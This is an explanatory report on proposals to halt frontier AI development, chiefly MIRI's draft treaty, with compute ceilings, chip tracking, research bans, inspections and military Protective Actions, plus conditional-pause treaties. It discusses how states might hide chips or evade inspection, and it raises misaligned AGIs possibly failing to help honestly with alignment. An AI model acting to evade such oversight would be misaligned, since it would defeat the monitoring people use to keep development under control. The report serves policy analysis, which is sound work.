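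The limit on post-training targets models that people can already download. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had released the parameters. No agreement can stop people from using those copies, but Scher and colleagues think one can prevent large modifications, which need many chips. Ordinary fine-tuning would often remain legal. If fine-tuning takes about 1% as much computing power as pre-training, as Heim and Koessler estimate, fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^23 FLOP, which is right at the limit.

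Training at the monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100 chips about a week. Hobbyists would not exceed that level by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed innocuous. Monitoring larger runs would also let officials see any progress that the agreement had failed to stop. They can test the resulting models under Article XIII and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change.

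One reader of MIRI's explanation warned that regulators would find the ceiling extreme, because the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher and California's for "frontier" models is a hundred times higher. The reader suspected that political feasibility had determined those thresholds, and MIRI agreed that its own work had focused on safety. Another reader argued that if someone could train ASI with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about a day, no state could enforce a low enough ceiling, so a plan should not depend on enforcing one. MIRI's draft assumes that dangerous training requires much more compute than that and will continue to for as long as the agreement lasts.

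### Finding and consolidating the chips

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with a combined speed above that of 16 H100s. That is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, roughly a sixth of the level at which ControlAI would require a compute licence. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are in machines whose connections carry more than 25 gigabits per second. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. MIRI compares the threshold to the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

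Very few individuals own 16 H100 chips. A developer with that many would need about two years to reach the training ceiling, so the two limits support each other. The limit of 16 is twice the level that *If Anyone Builds It* treats as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that it might have to come down to eight. But smaller clusters are harder to find, and MIRI concedes that states probably could not reliably monitor even the limit of 16.

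Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find all its covered clusters and move them into declared facilities. Each member would also give the coalition a register of the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, so that nobody could write chips off and repair them in secret.

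Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is under monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues want to track existing chips too, though some people would prefer to track only new ones, which will soon outnumber the old. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

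On the first day of their timetable, states would begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can find these from their size, waste heat and power lines, and inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use a comparable amount of electricity, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. By day 10, investigators would use sales records and interviews with technicians to find clusters above 1,000, and by day 100 they would find those above 100.

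Clusters of between 16 and 100 would take up to two years to find, but Article V gives members 120 days to find all of them, so states would miss the deadline even if everything went to plan. The delay would do little harm at first, because most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities. It would matter more if developers learned to train powerful models on small clusters.

### New chips and permitted uses

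Under Article VI, officials would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. They would need to monitor only a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, but they do not think this makes monitoring infeasible. A factory that officials could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

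Members could normally sell chips to one another, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell chipmaking equipment. Chips are useful for only a few years, while a state with its own factory could build up a supply and then leave the agreement.

Article VII covers how the chips are used. It is meant to allow inference on existing models while catching forbidden training. Inspectors would watch declared facilities continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Operators would declare what they were running, and officials could rerun some of that work to check. If officials could not be confident that a facility was complying, even because the inspectors' methods were too weak, its operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would then check that they stayed off.

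Chips with built-in controls might one day make the inspectors unnecessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that sufficiently secure ones would take two to five years to develop. One possible control is a switch that would let the United States and China jointly disable chips remotely.

Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive inspections, since neither government would otherwise sign. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find this unfair. Foreign inspectors would therefore also see the least of the places where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

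### A council of two

In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development. The September draft gave this job to a new International Superintelligence Agency, modelled partly on the bodies that oversee nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. By November, Scher and colleagues had given most of the power to the United States and China.

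| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| How it decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
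| Training methods for those runs | No approved list | Only methods on the approved list |
| Chip production | Tracked | Tracked, with a possible cap on yearly output |
| Amendments | Any member may propose one, and any member can block it | The council alone proposes and adopts them |

The two governments would pay for the coalition and choose the Director-General of its Coalition Technical Body, which keeps the chip registers, maintains the approved list and tests models. Either government could veto the body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that any workable agreement must include both countries, that neither would trust an agency's word about the other, and that a small council can act faster. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose status is disputed, could declare itself bound without joining. It already accepts nuclear inspections under a similar arrangement.

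If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, acting alone, could immediately change the FLOP limits, the size that defines a covered cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement, but the same requirement makes the agreement hard to strengthen. If a new training method made 10^24 FLOP dangerous, the Director-General could lower the ceiling to 10^23, but the old ceiling would return after a month if either the United States or China withheld its approval. A government that wanted looser rules would only have to do nothing while algorithms improved. Majority voting would have avoided this problem, but both powers would have had to accept being outvoted on a matter of national security.

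### Inspections and disputes

Much of the information about cheating would come from the members' own intelligence services. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers, offer them and their families asylum, and void any confidentiality contract that forbids reporting violations.

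If a member suspects that a site is breaking the rules, it can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a place that may not be on any register. Once the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. No country has to allow more than 20 such inspections a year, and both the host and the requesting member must accept the inspectors.

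The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, whereas the September draft required only a majority of the council's 15 members. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of its own sites, which would make the 24-hour rule much weaker against the two states most able to build ASI than against a smaller country. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other side would still have to find out by other means what was inside the site.

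Under the draft, a member that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is inadequate, the council can investigate. When it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These decisions also need consensus, so either of the two powers could block a ruling against itself.

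### Protective Actions

Article XII would let members use force. A member with credible evidence that someone is building ASI, or is about to, could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy a data centre in a military strike. The target could be another member or a country that never joined. The member would not need a vote beforehand. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

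The article also requires the attacker to publish a statement of what it is targeting and when it will stop, and to limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker may not annex territory or use the threat of ASI as a pretext for overthrowing a government. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues argue that states which understood the danger would act this way with or without a treaty, and that clear rules deter developers and make abuse less likely. The precedents they cite include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges and was reportedly created by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

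Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A promise not to retaliate is much less believable between the United States and China, and a strike by one on the other's data centres could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to avoid. Article II adds to the danger by treating every unauthorised run above the ceiling as an attempt to build ASI, so a modest violation could give another state a legal reason to attack. Preventing escalation would then depend on the requirement that the response be necessary and proportionate, and each state would judge for itself whether its response met that requirement before acting.

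### States that stay out and states that leave

A common objection to a pause is that reckless countries would overtake the cautious ones that stopped. Scher and colleagues accept the premise, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

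MIRI answers that a country outside the agreement would struggle to get advanced AI chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, almost nobody else could make them, and those already outside the agreement would wear out or become obsolete. Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders and could ban imports of their AI services. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

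This is a good answer for countries with few chips. It is weaker for countries that already have many, and MIRI considers it vital that all such countries join. Researchers outside the agreement could also keep improving algorithms until they needed fewer chips, though MIRI expects this to take many years in a country with little computing power.

The agreement has no end date, but a member may leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it is subject to Protective Actions like any other non-member. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with such demanding terms.

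A government that wanted to leave the agreement to build ASI would have no reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions. If the United States left, it would have to dismantle its AI data centres while China kept its own, and it is hard to imagine a president doing that. Scher and colleagues describe stronger safeguards, though their draft does not require them. Each power could install switches in the other's clusters to shut them down permanently, new chips could stop working unless several states renewed the chips' licences, or members could keep important hardware in third countries.

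### A halt that could last decades

Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest that researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would first need several years of success and broad agreement that their methods work for ASI. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project might then proceed cautiously, as MAGIC would in ControlAI's plan.

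Critics think a shorter pause might be enough if AI can do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that the first AGIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and that people could not be confident the systems were really helping. This is a reasonable case against relying on automated alignment research, but the halt would still leave alignment researchers without more capable models to study. The exemption for safety evaluations might reduce that problem, depending on how generously officials applied it.

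### The staged route

In mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept such a halt. Later that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and a scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. The statement does not commit any government to act. MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public concern.

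Scher and colleagues also describe six stages by which the two countries might get there:

1. Their leaders declare that they will not be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each starts tracking its own chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems every year, and warn each other before major training runs.
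3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for the economic and political effects of ASI.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The September draft had advised against smaller steps that would let AI research continue for now, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. The staged route is more realistic, since arms control has usually started with modest exchanges of information, but it is also slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. Companies could train models of any size during the first two stages, and by the third they might already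 have the AI researcher that the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Surveillance and breakout time

The agreement would require governments to gather AI hardware in a few places, inspect training runs and track certain researchers' employment. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is much worse, because a private company might build ASI with little public oversight and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states as safeguards against abuse.

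The comparison is strongest for a reader who expects someone to build an ASI that obeys its owners. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do that. Someone who doubts that ASI is near would see the surveillance as a definite harm, accepted to prevent a concentration of power that might not happen. Control by several states is also a weaker safeguard than it was in September, because two governments now hold all the votes.

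Other critics think the agreement is too lenient because it lets members keep their chips. This shortens breakout time, the time a state would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run at the ceiling in about three hours, so it could go far past the limit before other governments agreed on a response. If members destroyed their chips and closed the chip factories, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

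Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Because the chips would be consolidated, other states would know where they are and could disable them. The cap on yearly production would stop a member from building up a large reserve. How much warning these measures give depends on how far beyond 10^24 FLOP a state would have to go to reach ASI, and better algorithms shrink that distance.

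## MIRI's draft agreement: the ban on AI research and the problem of existing models

A ceiling on training holds AI back only if nobody finds a way to get more from the same computing power, so MIRI's draft also restricts AI research. Article VIII defines the restricted research, and Article IX describes how governments would check compliance. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls chip controls and research restrictions the two pillars of the agreement and argues that neither would be enough alone.

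### Three ways a training ceiling could fail

Scher and colleagues give three ways a ceiling could fail if research continued. The first is that algorithms might keep improving at their usual pace. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the clusters that inspectors must find. The draft's limit of 16 H100 chips would have to drop to a single chip after about two and a half years, and to an ordinary home computer a year or two later. Nobody knows whether governments could monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try.

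A single discovery could also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A breakthrough might make the agreement unsafe without giving governments any of the ample warning that steady gains would provide. A method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would be especially hard to contain, because the draft permits inference and small amounts of fine-tuning.

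The third danger is AI that does not use deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind the leading models. Candidates include brain-inspired AI and old-fashioned symbolic AI, which follows rules that people write. Scher and colleagues think such methods would probably need far less computing power, so counting chips would do little to stop them. As evidence that much more efficient algorithms are possible, they point out that people learn from far less data than current models do. They do not estimate how likely any of these methods is to succeed.

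Chip controls would not stop the research itself, because much of it needs little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 analysis which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster MIRI's draft would monitor, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would need bigger and more visible experiments to learn which of its ideas work at scale.

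### Article VIII: restricted research

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power needed to reach it.
- Ways of spreading training over many sites that would let someone build ASI outside the monitored facilities, and training methods designed to get around the FLOP limits.
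- Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The restrictions on chip research protect inspectors' ability to track chips and find hidden data centres. Inspectors can track new chips because only a few factories can make them, and a new manufacturing method might change that. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

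A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body would classify restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Members could not carry out Banned research and would have to prevent it on their territory. The draft does not assign any of the four kinds to either class, so it is unclear whether designing a better chip would only require a review or would be a crime.

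Members must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish Banned research, or provide controlled tools or chips for it. The list is long because AI research easily crosses borders. A company in one country could employ someone in a second who runs experiments on chips in a third, and all three governments would be responsible for stopping the work. The clause on teaching and publishing applies to governments, so national law would determine whether a private university could teach a banned method. Under the stricter reading in MIRI's summary, members also may not permit such sharing on their territory.

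The draft allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. That condition is hard to apply in advance. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, which looks like a specific application. Approving that work would have let through the breakthrough that Scher and colleagues use as their example. A division cautious enough to stop it would probably have stopped a lot of harmless translation research too.

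The September 2025 draft, from *If Anyone Builds It*, left less to judgement. Its Article VIII restricted any improvement in frontier methods that made AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covered all research into AI beyond machine learning and had no exemption for applications. In November, Scher and colleagues added the words "significantly" and "dramatically", and limited the coverage of other kinds of AI to research that might lead to ASI. These changes spare many researchers, but they also make the ban less effective against steady progress, which comes largely from small improvements that may not individually count as dramatic.

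The November wording may also miss research on inference. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that the ban should cover better algorithms for inference, but the four kinds mention only training methods and chips. Officials could argue that a much better way of running an existing model counts as "materially" advancing towards ASI, but a company could reasonably disagree.

One early reader summed up the article as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and bans it. The reader suggested firmer tests, such as requiring each project to declare a narrow task or banning any system that still works well when copied into another field, and warned that a committee under pressure could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. A co-author of the draft replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details. Scher's June 2026 paper still leaves open which research governments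 should ban.

### Article IX: interviews, auditors and penalties

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the restricted areas, explain the boundaries to them, and punish violations severely enough to deter them. The agency would also give researchers a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. Scher and colleagues leave the exact penalties to national law. They cite the prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, and suggest that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

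The United States and China would not rely on each other's agencies, so the Research Controls division would add international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

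Governments could also offer researchers other work. In 1994 several states set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, so that they would not help other countries build weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for the many specialists whom a halt on AI research would put out of work.

How intrusive the checks become depends on how many people are critical to frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues think the number is in the hundreds. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 names in six companies' lists of contributors to their models and an allowance for companies that publish no such list. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main hardware companies employ around a million people, and millions more have at least basic technical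 knowledge of AI. A government could regularly interview a few hundred people without much trouble. Extending the checks to everyone at the conferences would include many students and academics who have never worked on a leading model.

These checks are weakest against methods other than deep learning. Scher and colleagues concede that such work might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Those researchers may never have worked for an AI company, so they might not be on anyone's list.

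In an August 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban a weak point of the plan and described the checks as a "kitchen sink approach". In a later paper, Scher expects the law itself to prevent much of the banned research, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw from an illegal field. Scher's informal guess is that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The agreement can also still work despite some secret research if nobody can use the results on a large scale. Inspectors would reject an unfamiliar method in any large declared training run, so a secret project would have to train its models on hidden chips.

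### When an AI does the research

Article VIII requires each member to prevent Banned research by "any entity within its jurisdiction". A company that set AI agents to look for a better training algorithm would violate the ban just as if its employees had done the work, because the company is an entity even if the law does not treat the agents as entities.

A harder case arises when an agent given a permitted task, such as improving a medical model, discovers a general training method along the way. The draft does not specify whether the company would be at fault. The company could report the method through the channel for accidental discoveries, but only if someone there noticed what the agent had found.

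Article IX is much less suited to restricting research by AI, because interviews, employment records and prison sentences work on people. Auditors could read the logs of a company's AI agents, and the division could develop other checks, but the article describes none designed for AI research done by AI. The estimates of how many researchers matter also become less useful once copies of a model can replace them. Scher acknowledged in the August talk that tracking a small number of experts helps only as long as governments are mainly worried about humans.

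In the 2026 paper, Scher sees one advantage in AIs taking over research from people: closely monitoring an AI raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring a person. But anyone with a copy of an AI can make more copies, and some smaller models run on home computers. A secret project today generally needs both experts and chips, and investigators can look for either, but once AI is good enough at research, such a project will need only chips.

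### The argument for stopping before automation

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research. Until then, inspectors mainly have to check whether a data centre is training a new model. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while separate groups of chips can run a finished model with little communication between groups. Officials could therefore connect the groups with slow cables. The groups could still serve customers, but they would be very inefficient for a large training run.

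Slow cables do not help when the dangerous activity is inference. Suppose two data centres run the same model, one to answer customers' questions and the other to design a better training algorithm. An inspector might have to read the model's output to tell them apart. Governments would need to control what people use AI for as well as what they train. AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, for example, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough this screening is. They expect monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improve.

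Delay would also make the chips harder to control. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government data centres probably did not exist, but that governments might build some once they understood what ASI could do for them. A government that expected inspectors in a year would have a reason to hide chips before the inspectors arrived.

Stopping in time is difficult because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce an AI that can do AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These rules would make such a model less likely, but Scher admits that no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

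The draft allows inference because Scher and colleagues assumed, in the notes to Article VII, that existing models as of August 2025 did not "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance superintelligence through inference. They warned that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. In the version published that July, Scher and colleagues still claimed that their proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today." That claim is hard to defend now that AI completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision.

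If inspectors cannot distinguish prohibited research from ordinary use, Article VII becomes much stricter than it first appears. According to MIRI's summary, operators must shut down whatever inspectors cannot verify, and this rule covers prohibited research as well as training. In that case, the rule would close the data centres that run the leading models, and people would lose the existing AI services that the draft is meant to preserve. Members could avoid this by permitting only weaker models or by accepting less certainty than the article requires.

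### Free inquiry and the power to redefine research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that it is necessary here because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the rest of the agreement. This is a good reason to include a research ban in a halt, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that the world needs a halt.

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it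 dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher also discusses *Bernstein v. United States*, a cryptography case often cited for the principle that computer code is protected speech, but that case did not produce a binding precedent either.

Governments could begin with milder measures. In 2014 the United States paused government funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but did not ban the experiments. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially risky work with DNA. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by targeting the funding and publication of AI research. Such steps might influence universities, but they would do much less to stop the leading AI companies, which pay for their own research and keep much of it secret.

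The ban would also be easy to broaden. The Research Controls division could both interpret and change the definition of restricted research, and only the United States and China could veto the changes. If both found it convenient to classify a smaller country's AI project as a step towards ASI, the smaller country would have no vote. The draft's narrow wording offers some protection, but the division would decide how to apply it.

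The checks in the 2026 paper include sting operations, lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage harmless work by applying the rules badly. Protecting whistleblowers carries much less risk, and Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. A government could therefore leave out some of the most intrusive measures and still keep the most promising ones.

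### Automated alignment research instead of a long halt

The critics who prefer a short pause hope that AI would do much of the alignment research during it, and some AI companies share that hope. OpenAI created its Superalignment team, which it later disbanded, to automate this work, and automating it remains a major aim of Anthropic's alignment researchers.

Scher and colleagues doubt that the first AGIs could solve alignment quickly. They also argue that automating alignment research works only if those AGIs are aligned, or if people can get useful work out of misaligned ones, and they think both are unlikely. In 2025 they found that no AI company had published a detailed plan for doing it. They accept that the approach might work and that even a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but they consider it irresponsible to depend on either.

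One early critic of the draft agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it definitely would. The critic argued that a research ban would slow alignment research, which requires money, computing power and capable models as well as time. Researchers can both study these models and use them as assistants. Article VIII makes this problem worse because it has no explicit exemption for alignment research. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable, and the Research Controls division would have to decide whether to allow that method.

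A defender of the halt replied that alignment researchers could ask the governing body for more computing power. The defender also expected AI to have reached the limit of what was safe by the time any agreement took effect, and so saw little reason to allow more capable models soon afterwards.

Another objection is that a halt may not last long enough to be worthwhile. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's Plan A would have the United States and China prevent rapid AI-driven intelligence explosions while allowing slower progress. The plan would also require frontier developers to publish their training methods, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

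Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) that the group rejects a complete shutdown because it expects such an agreement to be unstable. In the comments, a supporter of the plan gave around a 50% chance that even Plan A would collapse or seriously weaken by about 2040. If agreements are that fragile, it makes sense to use the time to do alignment research with better models, but those models would also be available to anyone who broke the agreement. Another reader doubted that people could keep control of millions of expert-level AIs for that long, and expected superintelligence within a few years.

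Allowing research but restricting the use of its results creates a further danger. Under Plan A, a governing body would decide which new algorithms were too dangerous to use, but companies would already have made them public. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country that broke the agreement could adopt all of these algorithms almost immediately. MIRI's ban would prevent them from accumulating, if governments could enforce it. It would do less to limit the growing number of chips, because the draft lets chip production continue and makes a yearly cap optional.

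Existing models have also become more useful for alignment research since MIRI published its draft. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, AI agents made much more progress on a safety problem than two human researchers did. The draft would probably let researchers keep using such models after the halt began, which weakens the objection that a halt would leave alignment research without capable assistants. But a model that can design alignment experiments can probably also help design better training algorithms. The draft permits inference on the assumption that existing models could not do this well enough to matter.

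## Conditional treaties: a pause that begins when a danger sign appears

MIRI's draft would stop large training runs on the day it took effect. Under a conditional treaty, states would promise to stop AI work if a danger sign appears, and companies could keep developing AI until then. The states would have to agree in advance on what counts as the sign, who decides that it has appeared, and which work must stop.

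The idea began as a proposal for companies. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer pause some of its research whenever one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause too, while researchers investigated the model. Competition law was a serious obstacle, because rivals may break it by agreeing to hold back their products. A treaty would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying their governments.

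### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory first proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024. Development would pause when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, determine that the risks have become unacceptable. In March 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten set out the provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety* as a list of recommendations, leaving the legal text for later. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

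The treaty proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten uses a compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer could exceed it by accepting close oversight, whereas MIRI's draft sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The proposal gives no number for its threshold. The safety institutes would set it, decide how to count the FLOP, revise both over time, and add other measures if computing power proved a poor guide.

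In the review that precedes the recommendations, earlier proposals begin regulation at levels ranging from 10^21 FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, to 10^25 FLOP, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Robert Trager and co-authors suggested 10^24. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory exceed 10^23, and would bar everyone, including that laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors defined their levels by risk instead of FLOP, with a ban on "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is closest to this last approach, but it exempts no laboratory, so it avoids the main objection to MAGIC.

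Above the threshold, a safety institute or another public body would test each model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers would have some access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes could also demand a safety case. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and governance, including its "safety culture", meaning whether staff treat safety as the first priority. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses this at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much computing power each uses.

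If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must make sure that its developer pauses work on it. Read literally, this provision applies only to the model that was found dangerous. A competitor with a slightly less advanced model could keep developing it until that model failed an audit too, and might take the lead in the meantime.

The provisions also leave the burden of proof unclear. They place it on the developer by saying the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but on the institutes by requiring a pause only if they determine that it does. Most audits would probably establish neither. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom the review cites, adds that a good score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show that a model is dangerous, since a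 model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests whose results would persuade any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

The institutes would work as a network, partly because each may be able to examine secret models only in its own country. They would have to accept one another's results. An American institute would judge OpenAI's models and a Chinese body would judge DeepSeek's. In early 2025, however, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that shared similar work. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but each government would remain responsible for ordering the pause. A government that did not want to pause could put pressure on the institute whose finding would require it to do so.

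Scholefield, Martin and Barten consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives to join. States that meet international standards would, for example, restrict trade in AI products with states that do not, as Trager and co-authors propose. The provisions that Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend contain no incentives. One early reader doubted that the strongest countries would give up their advantage, citing how hard it is to get large economies to accept meaningful limits on carbon emissions.

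This treaty does not name automated AI research as a trigger. The institutes would look for unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. "AI development" appears only in the review, in other researchers' lists of capabilities worth testing for, one of which concerns loss of control. An institute could therefore decide that a model's skill at AI research makes it too dangerous, but the provisions do not require it to test for that skill. They also do not require a new audit when a company uses an approved model to help design the next one.

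### A one-month pause at the start of an intelligence explosion

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a trigger that does concern self-improvement. *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published on 26 January 2026, proposes that the United States commit in advance to stopping frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion begins. MacAskill presents it as unfinished work.

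A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun. The panel would consider technical benchmarks, figures on AI investment and economic indicators, but would not be bound by them. MacAskill wants the moment to come early enough that AI is not yet a serious threat and no country is far more powerful than the rest, so that threats such as withholding essential equipment are still effective. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see what is happening and can use capable AI to help them think.

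During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on the problems that very fast progress would bring. Subjects would include limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and possible rights for digital beings. Any country that verifiably paused its own frontier development could send delegates, though MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say. Joining the pause would be voluntary for other countries, and the delegates could extend it if they needed more time.

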